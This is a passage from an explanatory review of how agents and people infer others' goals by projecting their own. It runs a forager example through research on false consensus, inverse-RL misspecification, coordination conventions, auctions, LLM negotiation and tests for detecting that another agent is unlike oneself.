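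Projection can still be informative. In a third experiment, 122 students gave their own answers to 40 statements from a personality test and estimated how many adults would agree with each. Their estimates were too high for statements they agreed with, relative to the others. Warning them about this bias did not reduce it, nor did showing them the true percentage after each estimate. Still, their estimates had a small positive correlation with the true percentages, 0.07. This fell to 0.01 after statistically controlling for the students' own answers, which suggests that the little they got right about which statements were popular came from projection.

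Students with typical answers should have relied on themselves more than students with unusual ones, but both groups projected equally. This would help explain why the false consensus effect is much stronger among people in the minority, according to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect tends to be larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. One student may imagine the sandwich board as a joke among friends and another as a public humiliation, and each then predicts how others would respond to the scene they have in mind. Part of their error is then about the situation rather than about what others want. People might also claim that their choice is common in order to look normal, but a chapter from FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research,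 reports that a 1985 meta-analysis found no support for this explanation.

People don't project every trait equally. The Max Planck Institute's *Do people perceive others as being similar to themselves?* (2022) describes research by Isabel Thielmann, which found that people assume others share the characteristics that match their own values. In the study that Krueger and Clement built on, students over-projected onto people in general and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. That fits the exchangeability condition, at least roughly, because people seem to treat themselves as a sample of the groups they belong to.

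### Learning a partner's tastes

The experiments on false consensus concern populations, whereas goal inference usually concerns one particular agent that the observer can keep learning about. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) studied how people's own tastes affect that learning in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*. Thirty-one hungry participants bid on snacks to show how much they liked them, then learned which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times. After every guess, participants saw feedback that was correct 80% of the time, and each correct guess earned a penny.

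Participants made more errors on pairs where the partner's taste differed from their own. This gap in errors was largest at the start, as expected if participants used their own taste as a prior, but it remained in the last ten rounds, when performance had stopped improving.

To explain this, Tarantola and colleagues modelled each guess as a marker that drifts towards one of two answers. Evidence sets the marker's average direction, and noise randomly shifts it. In the model that best fitted both the guesses and the response times, participants' own preferences had two separate effects. They influenced the participant's initial belief about the partner, an effect that feedback gradually overrode. They also moved the marker's starting point closer to the participant's own favourite on every trial, however much evidence had accumulated.

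Another 30 people did the same task without being told that the answers were anyone's choices, and their own tastes influenced them in much the same way. A good part of what looks like reasoning about another person from oneself may therefore be a general bias towards things one likes. Participants who knew they were learning about a person made better first guesses because they also used their knowledge of which snacks were popular.

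Tarantola and colleagues then simulated every participant learning the tastes of every other. Learners with both effects, at the strength seen in the experiment, were right 0.69 percentage points more often than neutral learners. A prior based on one's own taste was most useful on the first guess, where it could add 7.2 points. By the end it had almost no effect, while the lasting bias still added about 0.2 points. The lasting bias helped because the simulated learners made random slips, and a slip towards one's own favourite is more likely to be correct than a slip in a random direction. A program that always chose the better-supported answer would make no such slips, so the lasting bias would not help it.

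All of these gains required the learners' tastes to predict each other. When the simulation assigned tastes at random, both kinds of influence made learners worse than neutral ones, although at the strength seen in the experiment the loss was smaller than the gain had been. If p is the probability that tastes are unrelated, the expected benefit of relying on oneself is

E = p · V_random + (1 − p) · V_predictive

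where each V is the gain or loss in that case. Of the settings that the researchers simulated, the participants' own did best when p was between 0.05 and 0.37. Relying on oneself is therefore a reasonable bet in a population of snack eaters, and a bad one where the agents' goals are probably unrelated.

In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Barnby, Raihani and Dayan (2022) found that people predicted others more accurately, and attributed less harmful intent to them, when the others were similar to themselves. This suggests that dissimilarity can affect how people judge someone's motives as well as how accurately they predict that person's actions.

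Two agents can also be partly alike, and people can make use of that. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), groups of four searched for salt on a grid. Each player had 14 clicks and a separate map of rewards. The maps had a correlation of about 0.6, so good areas tended to overlap but the best squares differed. Players could see where the others clicked and what those clicks earned.

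After one player found a high reward, the others became more likely to click on the same square, but the increase was larger for the squares next to it, so they used each other's results without copying exactly. The best-fitting model treated another player's reward like one's own, but with extra noise. In simulated evolution, this strategy also took over every starting population. The human players assumed too much noise, about 12.6 on the model's scale compared with an optimum of about 3.3, so they learned less from others than they could have. Krueger and Clement similarly found that people underuse other people's answers.

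When Witt and colleagues lowered the correlation to 0.1 and kept the instructions the same, the best-fitting model used no information about the other players. People had evidently noticed that the others' rewards were no longer much help in predicting their own. Krueger and Clement's students, by contrast, kept projecting after seeing the true percentages. The salt task may have made the mismatch easier to notice, because a player who followed a misleading neighbour got a poor reward on the next click. The task was also easier than Ana's, because the players saw each other's rewards directly and used them to predict their own, whereas Ana has to use her own rewards to predict Ben's, which she can't see.

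## When does the assumption mislead an agent?

Unlike the players in the salt task, Ana doesn't find out at once when she has misjudged her neighbour. Until she sees her score at nightfall, she may not be able to tell a good inference from one that rests on a false assumption.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose Ben wants truffles, which are not on Ana's list of three foods. At each step a forager can move in one of four directions or stand still. Ana watches four of Ben's moves and runs her own policy from his position. It gives each move a probability of 0.10 if the goal is nuts and 0.05 if the goal is berries or mushrooms. Starting from equal priors,

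P(nuts | four moves) = 0.10⁴ / (0.10⁴ + 0.05⁴ + 0.05⁴) ≈ 0.89

Ana is now 89% sure that Ben wants nuts. But someone choosing among the five actions at random would make each of these moves with probability 0.20. Ben's path is 16 times as likely under random choice as under the explanation that he wants nuts, and 256 times as likely as under the explanation that he wants berries or mushrooms. Ana can't tell from the 89% that all three of her explanations do worse than chance, because Bayes' rule compares them only with each other.

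After eight such moves she would be 99% sure. If Ben takes action a with probability p(a), the logarithm of her odds for nuts over berries changes at each move by an average of

Σ p(a) · log [π(a | nuts) / π(a | berries)]

This average is positive whenever assuming that Ben likes nuts predicts his behavior better than assuming that he likes berries, even if both predictions are very poor. Small advantages add up over a long walk, so Ana becomes almost certain of whichever goal on her list is least wrong.

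The mistake leads her to value picking up the nut at her feet at 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, so she picks it up and loses a point, because neither forager likes nuts. With no model of Ben, she would have left it on the ground. Self Other-Modeling has the same weakness, since its agents always act on the top-ranked goal in their list.

### What can differ between two agents

A missing goal is one of several kinds of difference that can mislead Ana. The table gives an example of each, and Ben may differ from her in more than one way at once.

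| What differs | Ben's situation | What Ana concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal set | He wants truffles, which grow near the nut trees | He wants nuts |
| Reward function | He likes nuts, but she scores his basket by her own taste for berries | He is doing badly |
| Abilities or role | He wants nuts but can't climb, so he walks past the trees | He doesn't want nuts |
| Way of choosing | He wants nuts but avoids the dark path that leads to most of them | He wants mushrooms |
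| Intent to mislead | He wants nuts but walks towards the berries while she is watching | He wants berries |

Misjudging another agent's rewards does harm only if that agent's true rewards would lead it to act differently than the assumed rewards would. This is why unequal apple values made so little difference in Clean Up.

Differences in ability are easy to overlook, but they change what an agent can infer from another's choice. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to want nuts or either of two other things. She would walk past a nut tree one time in ten if she wanted nuts and nine times in ten if she wanted something else, and she expects Ben to do the same. When Ben walks past, her probability that he wants nuts falls from 1/3 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%. But Ben can't climb, so he would have walked past whatever he wanted, and her estimate should have stayed at 1/3. Researchers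 call this error a misspecified choice set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and co-workers showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

An opponent can also produce misleading evidence on purpose. Suppose Ana and Ben now have separate baskets, and Ana likes to pick all of whatever food Ben wants before he reaches it. Ben wants nuts, so he takes two steps towards the berries. Ana would seldom take those steps unless she wanted berries, so she becomes fairly sure that Ben wants them and hurries off to pick them. Ben then turns back to collect the nuts.

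An agent that infers others' goals with a self-model can allow for such a trick only if it would use the trick itself, so an honest forager is easy to fool. If Ana had learned to make false starts herself, her policy would give Ben's steps a higher probability given the goal of nuts, and she would be less sure of his goal.

### Errors in the assumed way of choosing

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed planner, or decision rule, are harmless. They studied three standard rules:

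- Under optimality, the agent takes only the best actions.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely, and a larger β makes it more consistent.
- Under maximal causal entropy, it balances reward against keeping its actions random, with a weight α on the randomness.

Suppose the observer assumes one rule, the other agent follows a different one, and the observer has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate call the observer's rule robust to this error if every reward function that fits the data is equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

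The optimality rule is not robust to any error, even under the weaker standard. Under that standard, the Boltzmann rule is robust to any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Ana would then still learn what is best for Ben even if he were clumsy in many ways. But he breaks the condition if he avoids the dark path even when it is his best route.

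Under the stricter standard, the only acceptable error is a wrong β for the Boltzmann rule and a wrong α for the causal entropy rule. A wrong β is acceptable because it rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. If Ben's β is half of what Ana assumes, she infers rewards half as large as the true ones. She could still go wrong if she compared the size of his gains with her own.

All three rules can infer the wrong rewards when an agent assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose Ben values berries and nuts equally, and he can have one berry now or three nuts two steps later. His discount factor is 0.5, so the nuts are worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 berries to him and he takes the berry. Ana assumes he shares her discount factor of 0.9. If he also valued the two foods equally, the nuts would be worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 berries to him and he would wait for them. She therefore concludes that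 he values a nut at most 1/2.43, or 0.41, as much as a berry. A wrong belief about how actions change the state can also lead an agent to infer the wrong rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no error bound below 0.5 holds for every reward function.

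To see why, take any reward function R and add a term built from a function Φ, which gives each state a number:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γ_Ben · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When Ben adds up his discounted rewards, each +Φ cancels the −Φ of the next step. Only the term for the starting state remains, and he can't change that. He therefore behaves identically under R and R′, so Ana infers the same reward function in both cases. But with her own discount factor, the terms don't fully cancel, leaving (γ_Ben − γ_Ana)Φ(s′) at every step. If Ben's discount factor is 0.98, Ana's is 0.99, and Φ is 1,000 in some state, R′ contains an extra −10 for each visit to that state, which could outweigh everything in R. R and R′ are then very different under Ana's discount factor, and the one reward function she infers can't be close to both.

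Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small differences in behaviour. If the assumed rule is continuous, as the Boltzmann and causal entropy rules are, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost as far apart as the scale allows.

These are worst cases. The example needs a reward function containing an enormous Φ, and none of the three tastes on Ana's list has one. Skalse and Abate point out that limiting the possible reward functions may remove the counterexamples, as long as the true reward function is still included. A short list of goals therefore protects Ana from this problem but exposes her to the truffle problem. Skalse and Abate also cite somewhat encouraging experiments by Chan and co-workers, in which a wrong decision rule led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the rule became more accurate.

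### The same goal, but a different convention

Ana can misunderstand Ben even if they want the same thing and are equally good at getting it. Suppose the nut trees are on the far side of a pond, and the paths round the left and right are equally long. Ana learned to go left for nuts, while Ben learned to go right. Ana would take the right-hand path one time in ten if she wanted nuts or berries, and nine times in ten if she wanted mushrooms. So when Ben goes right to get nuts, she becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 82% sure that he wants mushrooms. If Ben told her his goal, that would correct her belief, but they would still keep meeting head-on on the narrow path.

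A habit like this is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, in which their goals differ.

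Conventions cause trouble for agents trained by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves. The copies all have the same habits, so an agent never needs to learn that a partner might follow a different convention. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested such agents in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each delivery, so they share the goal of making as much soup as possible.

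The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human play. People are less efficient cooks, which explains some of the drop. But an agent that had trained with that program did much better with it, so the self-play agents were also cooperating badly.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during any given part of the task. When a person went the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave up. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, so an agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

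Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people to play in five kitchens. An agent trained with a partner that imitated human play outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers also measured how well each agent's policy predicted what people did, which is close to a direct test of a self-model, and the self-play policies predicted poorly.

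These failures are specific to cooperation. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a competitive game in which an agent prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent counts on its partner to make the best choice and expects 8 points, but gets 1 because the partner chooses differently.

They also suggested that training one agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jha and co-workers that supports this. In that study, self-play across many computer-generated kitchens made agents better at working with unfamiliar partners.

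But it didn't get rid of conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and found that, when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of the ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler game, two agents score only if they meet at one of two locations. Agents that had trained by self-play on many maps coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners and maps. Training with varied partners and maps also gave the best results with 73 human players in two kitchens, so the problem now looks much more tractable than it did in 2019, at least in small kitchens.

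The scores that programs get when playing with each other are still a poor guide to how well they will work with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reviews evidence of this from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

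Language-model agents have similar trouble. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested them in a signalling game in which an agent can either accept a penalty to reveal what it knows or send a signal without a penalty that its partner might misinterpret. The agents were so averse to the penalty that they adopted arbitrary signals, and they justified their own choice as the one "natural" convention. Agents that wrote programs to play for them often based a convention on alphabetical order, then failed to agree on the ordering. Most failures in the study's other tests also came from assuming a shared convention that didn't exist. This looks very much like agents projecting their habits, rather than their goals, onto their partners.

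In *Overcooked*, an agent can also get a partner's goal wrong. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. An agent that had trained only with partners who made onion soup spoiled the person's plan. Training with a wider range of onion-soup makers, including some who moved clockwise around the kitchen and some who moved anticlockwise, would not have prepared it for a partner who wanted tomato soup.

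### Bidders who project their tastes

Economists have worked out what projection does to people who compete for the same object. Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, start from the evidence for the false consensus effect and assume that bidder i perceives the value that rival j puts on the object as

t̂_j = α · t_i + (1 − α) · t_j

Here t_i and t_j are the two bidders' true values, and α measures projection. At α = 0 the bidder makes no mistake, and at α = 1 the bidder thinks everyone else shares their taste. Bidders don't know each other's values, so they imagine a range of possible rivals, each more similar to themselves than they should be.

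In one example, Bruce and Sheila are bidding for an apartment in Melbourne. The average bidder values it at $500,000. Bruce dislikes city life and values it at $300,000, while Sheila grew up nearby and values it at $700,000. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so everyone should bid less than the apartment is worth to them. Sheila overestimates how much her rivals want it and bids too much.

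More surprisingly, so does Bruce. On average, he underestimates how much his rivals value the apartment, but he can expect to win only against someone who values it less than he does. He imagines such a person would value it only slightly less, so he thinks he must bid high to win.

Suppose two bidders each have a value for the apartment that is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million. A bidder's best bid is the average of the rival's possible values below the bidder's own value, t. Without projection, that average is t/2. A bidder who projects thinks the rival's value is at least αt, which raises the average to (1 + α)t/2. With α = 0.5, Bruce bids $225,000 instead of $150,000, and Sheila bids $525,000 instead of $350,000. The seller's average revenue rises from about $333,000 to $500,000.

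A false model of another agent does no harm if the best action doesn't depend on that model. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid one's true value whatever the others want, so Bruce and Sheila can be completely wrong about each other and still bid correctly.

A seller who knows that buyers project can profit from it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, design an auction that gives a buyer a good deal only if every rival reports the same value range as that buyer. Buyers who project think this is likely, while the seller knows it is rare, so the offer costs the seller less than the buyers think it is worth. In a simulation with four buyers and ten value ranges, the seller earned $20.91 per item, compared with $16.84 in a second-price auction. Lu and Zhang took the general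 price level from eBay records but assumed that buyers project, so the simulation shows what a seller could gain from such buyers but doesn't measure how common they are.

Projection also distorts what bidders learn from each other. Suppose the apartment needs repairs, and each bidder has a private estimate of the cost. In an auction with rising prices, a third bidder, Priscilla, drops out early. Bruce assumes that she dislikes the city as he does, which would explain her exit. Sheila assumes that Priscilla loves the neighbourhood as she does, so she concludes that Priscilla expects expensive repairs. Sheila then expects higher repair costs than Bruce does, and may lose the apartment even though she wants it most.

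The theory fits the fact that people often bid too much in first-price auctions, but so do other explanations. Risk aversion, for instance, would make people bid more to avoid losing, although Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an argument that it can't explain all the evidence.

### Changing only the reader's payoffs

Bruce and Sheila saw the same bidder drop out and drew different conclusions because their tastes differed. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents for the same error. Pairs of agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Every agent had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it.

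On two of the issues, the sides cared to different degrees, so both could gain by trading one for the other. They were directly opposed on a third and wanted the same outcome on a fourth, and the fifth mattered little to either. Li and colleagues generated 40 such scenarios. They ran each one with two families of models in both seats, and told the agents either to be honest about their priorities or to feel free to misrepresent them, for a total of 160 negotiations. Because the researchers had generated the tables, they knew exactly what each agent wanted and what each of the 3,125 possible deals was worth.

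They then kept the transcripts unchanged and asked a language model to read them and report what one negotiator, called the partner, cared about most. In the main test, the model had not taken part in the negotiation but had its own points table. Its table gave the issues the same weights as the partner's table in one condition and reversed those weights in the other. The partner's words and offers were identical in both conditions.

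The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time with matching payoffs and 51.6% of the time with reversed payoffs, a difference of 15 points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). Both rates are well above the 20% expected from random guessing, so the reader did learn something from the transcripts, but the difference shows that its own interests also affected its answers.

Most of the difference came from matched payoffs raising the reader's score. An outside reader whose payoffs were neither matched nor reversed scored 53.8%, only about two points more than one with reversed payoffs. That gap was probably small because the two negotiators in a scenario never had the same top priority, so ordinary payoffs already pointed the reader to the wrong issue. The matched reader had no more evidence than the others and scored higher only because its own preferences happened to be the right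 answer. Li and colleagues point out that a test whose characters all want similar things will overstate how well a model understands other minds.

The researchers argue that a perfect reader would have given the same answer in both conditions, which is slightly too strict. A reader who knows nothing about the population can reasonably treat its own top priority as a sample of one. With five issues, Laplace's rule of succession then raises the probability that the partner shares that priority from 1/5 to 1/3 before the reader sees any of the transcript. Some of the shift could therefore be sensible reasoning by a reader that didn't know how the scenarios were built. Even so, a reader with reversed payoffs would be wrong to rely on its own priorities here.

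Other irrelevant changes mattered less, so the model wasn't simply suggestible. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone, with the same offers, changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior didn't change it, although the reader expected a senior partner to hold out for a slightly better deal.

The model's stated confidence was never very high, and it was almost useless as a warning of errors. It averaged 0.537 when the model identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when it did not.

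A single model answered all 2,880 questions in the study, so another model might project more or less. The effect was between 13.8 and 17.5 points whichever family of models had written the transcript and whichever seat it had taken. Li and colleagues used ready-made language models without training them, so their result doesn't measure how much a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in self-model would project. It does show that an agent can project without being designed to use itself as a model.

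The evidence that projection made the negotiations go badly is weaker. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but on average they lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. Only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. Permission to mislead made little difference, with losses of 21.6% compared with 19.5% under honest instructions. Pairs who understood each other better than the median did only slightly better, losing 20.0% compared with 21.3% for the rest.

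In 76.6% of deals, the agents also failed to get the best outcome on the issue where they wanted the same thing. They would have failed about as often by picking at random among the deals acceptable to both. Human negotiators often make the same mistake, because they assume that the other side's interests are opposed to theirs. On this issue, the agents would have done better to assume that their partner wanted the same outcome as they did, because they would then have recognised the shared interest every time.

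## How can an agent detect that the other is not like it?

When Ben wanted truffles, Ana became 89% sure that he wanted nuts, and nothing in her calculation could have revealed the mistake. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study agents that choose among several guesses about how another agent behaves. They point out that such beliefs measure only how likely the guesses are relative to each other. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the same objection to robots that learn what people want. Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty tries to identify the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of them is correct. To find out whether Ben is like her at all, Ana needs to test her guesses against something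 outside her list.

### Comparing the self-model with an outside alternative

Random choice is one such standard. Each of Ben's four moves was twice as likely if he was choosing at random (0.20) as if he wanted nuts (0.10), so the odds against nuts, Ana's best explanation, are 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

Even this comparison overstates how well the self-model fits, because Ana picked nuts as the goal after seeing the moves. Beforehand, all three goals were equally likely, so the self-model's probability for the four moves, averaged over the goals, was (0.10⁴ + 0.05⁴ + 0.05⁴)/3 = 0.0000375. The probability under random choice was 0.0016, which makes the odds about 43 to 1 in favor of random choice.

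Ana's conclusion should depend on how sure she was at the start that Ben was like her. Suppose she was 95% sure and gave a 5% probability to his choosing at random. After the four moves, she should be only 31% sure that he is like her. If he isn't, she can't learn anything about his taste from his moves, so the probability that he prefers nuts returns to 1/3. Averaged over both possibilities, that probability is now about 0.50, which makes the nut at her feet worth almost nothing to her, compared with 0.78 before. After one more such move she should leave it on the ground, so an initial doubt of 5% is enough to prevent most of the damage.

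However, a self-model can easily do as well as random choice and still be wrong. When Ben wanted nuts but was afraid of the dark, he took the sunny path every morning. If there are two paths, random choice gives the sunny one a probability of 0.5. Ana's model gives it the same probability if she thinks he wants mushrooms, so the odds between her model and random choice stay even however long she watches.

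A better alternative model would learn from Ben's choices. Suppose it predicts the sunny path with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n sunny mornings, the same counting rule Ana used to estimate how common her own taste was. The probability of seven sunny mornings in a row is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 7/8 = 1/8. Under the self-model, which assumes Ben wants mushrooms, it is 1/128. The odds against the self-model are again 16 to 1, but in a case that a comparison with random choice could never detect.

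Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this kind of counting to judge whether something has goals at all. They watch a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and compare two explanations of its movement, each with a starting probability of 1/2. The first is that the triangle is an "agent" that wants to reach a balloon and usually takes a best step towards it. The second is that it is a "device" that reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The device model counts how often the triangle takes each action for each combination of cell and last move.

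The odds were over 200 million to 1 in favour of a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent when it went straight to a balloon. A clumsy trip that took 66 steps instead of 36 still looked like an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach by any other means.

The triangle also set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A model with a fixed goal explained this worse than the device model did, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it far better than either. If Ana's model doesn't allow for such changes and Ben changes his mind halfway through the morning, she may wrongly conclude that he is unlike her.

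After 100 random moves, the calculation gave the device a probability of 92%. But a model that gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have made those moves about 20 times as likely as the device model did. The 92% is also relative to the models being compared, so Ana should keep random choice among them even after she finds a better alternative.

### Looking for agents that resemble oneself

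Kuhn and colleagues, whose self-model learned to imitate an agent heading for the edge of a grid, ask how a program can discover which parts of its environment are agents. For all the program knows, an apple that falls off a table might have wanted to fall. They suggest using resemblance to the program itself as the clue, so that it treats something as an agent if it can predict that thing's behaviour with a variation of its own networks.

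The program sees the grid but receives no labels that say what is an agent or which actions it took. For each possible action, the program predicts the next state and estimates how much the supposed agent would value it. It turns these values into action probabilities and uses them to mix the predictions:

p(s′ | s, agent) = Σ P(a) · q(s′ | s, a)

Training reduces the difference between this mixture and what happens next. It also penalises the program for spreading its bets evenly over the actions.

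Because the program learned to imitate the real agent despite the randomly moving decoy, Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it had implicitly distinguished the two. They didn't have the program label them or measure how often it would mislabel them. A random walk is also an easy decoy to reject, since no model can predict it well. A decoy that runs in circles would be harder to reject, because it is predictable but has no goal. They ran the experiment five times in one small grid, and they list multiple real agents, changing policies and partly hidden grids among the conditions they have yet to test.

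This feasibility test is meant for finding an agent fairly similar to the observer and is poorly suited to discovering a dissimilar one. If Ana used it and Ben was too different from her, she would notice that her networks couldn't predict him, but she would conclude that he had no goals when he actually had unfamiliar ones.

### Testing a model without a rival

Ana can also check whether Ben's walk is less probable under her model than the walks the model generates. A low probability alone isn't enough to reject the model, because any particular long walk is improbable even under the correct model.

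Suppose that at each step Ana's model for nuts gives one move a probability of 0.60 and each of the other four 0.10. A forager who followed the model would take one of the less likely moves 40% of the time. The probability of four such moves in a row is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and the probability of six is 0.4%. If Ana rejects a model when this probability falls below 1%, she will reject this one after six such moves, even if she has no other explanation of what Ben is doing.

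Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a general test of this kind, which works as follows:

1. At each step, the observer records the other agent's real action and draws an action from its own model of that agent in the same situation.
2. It scores both sequences of actions against the model and averages the difference between the scores over time.
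3. It draws N more sequences from the model and calculates the same difference for each. These show what to expect if the model is correct.
4. It fits a curve to the results and rejects the model if the real difference lies too far from the curve's peak.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. This helps early on, when the differences are often lopsided. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy divide the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak, and reject the model if the ratio is below 0.01. They call the ratio a p-value, although a p-value is normally an area under the curve. For a symmetrical bell curve, their rule rejects a model when the difference is more than about three standard deviations from the middle, which would happen to a correct model about once in 400 checks.

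They used three scores. The first is the probability that the model gave to the real action, divided by the probability of the model's favourite action, and averaged over all t steps so far:

z₁ = (1/t) Σ π(a_τ) / max π(a)

The second, z₂, measures how close the real action's probability is to the probabilities of the actions the model would typically choose. The third, z₃, compares how often each action occurred overall with how often the model predicted it.

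One score may not be enough to detect a difference like Ben's fear of the dark. If Ana thinks he wants mushrooms, her model gives both paths a probability of 0.5, so z₁ and z₂ are the same whichever path he takes. But z₃ can detect the difference, because the model predicts that he will take the sunny path on half the mornings and he takes it on all of them.

In their first experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each. The agents acted at random, with a new set of action probabilities at every step. The observer had a correct model in half of the interactions and a wrong one in the rest. The test was often correct at close to 100% of steps, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. Fifty extra sequences were enough for this accuracy, and the test took less than 10 milliseconds per step.

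The exception was z₃ on its own. It hardly ever exposed a wrong model, because over a long interaction all of these random agents use every action about equally often. Adding z₁ solved the problem.

The agents adapted to each other as they played 78 simple two-player games. Their behaviour came from decision trees, neural networks or strategies that lead, follow and punish. The test seldom rejected a correct model, but it often failed to reject a wrong one. Changing the scores made no difference.

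The problem was that the observer only watched. A decision tree specifies how an agent will respond to each thing the other player might do, and an observer that always plays the same way may see only a few of its branches. Suppose Ben walks exactly as Ana would, except that he turns back when somebody blocks his path, whereas she would wait. Ana won't see this difference, however long she watches, if she always keeps out of his way.

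Ana can probe by stepping onto the path to see what he does. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the observer act at random so that it explored more of the other agent's behaviour. Accuracy rose a great deal for decision trees but stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because some of the "wrong" networks behaved almost exactly like the right ones. Ana gathers fewer berries when she moves at random, but if a difference appears only when she does something new, probing lets her find it before she does that thing for real.

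Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test should work on self-models, because it accepts any model that gives a probability for each action, and Ana's own policy, run from Ben's position, is such a model. However, they did not design the test for self-models or try it on one. Ana would test her policy once with each of the three goals on her list, and decide that Ben is unlike her only if all three versions fail. If Ben is like her and has one of these goals, she can wrongly decide that he is unlike her only if the test rejects the version with his goal, so testing three goals doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm.

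The test assumes that the observer can work out everything the other agent's choice depends on. Ben's choice depends on what he thinks Ana wants, which she can't see. A Self Other-Modeling agent assumes that its partner knows its goal, so a rejection might mean that Ben has misread Ana, even though he is otherwise just like her. Evidence is also scarce, because an agent takes only ten turns in an episode of the Coin game. Ana would need to combine many episodes with the same partner and allow for a new goal in each.

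### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

An observer can trust its model of the other agent partially. In the Boltzmann rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where β usually stands for how consistently the other agent chooses good actions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018) interprets β as how much the observer should trust its model. If the other agent keeps taking actions that the model rates as low-value, the observer lowers β, and its predictions spread over more of the possible actions.

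Suppose that β = 1 gives Ana's usual predictions, with a probability of 0.60 for the best move towards the nuts and 0.10 for each of the other four. At β = 2, these become 0.90 and 0.025. At β = 0, Ben chooses at random, so every move has a probability of 0.20. If Ana starts with equal weight on the three values and Ben makes four of the less likely moves, β = 0 ends up with 94% of the probability. Its odds against β = 1 are 16 to 1, as before. Ana's model of Ben now includes the comparison with random choice, so her predictions about his next move automatically become more cautious as her trust declines.

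Fisac and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to cross a room without hitting a person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to the drone, which kept track of about ten values of β and gradually discounted older evidence. They compared this drone with two whose β was fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10.

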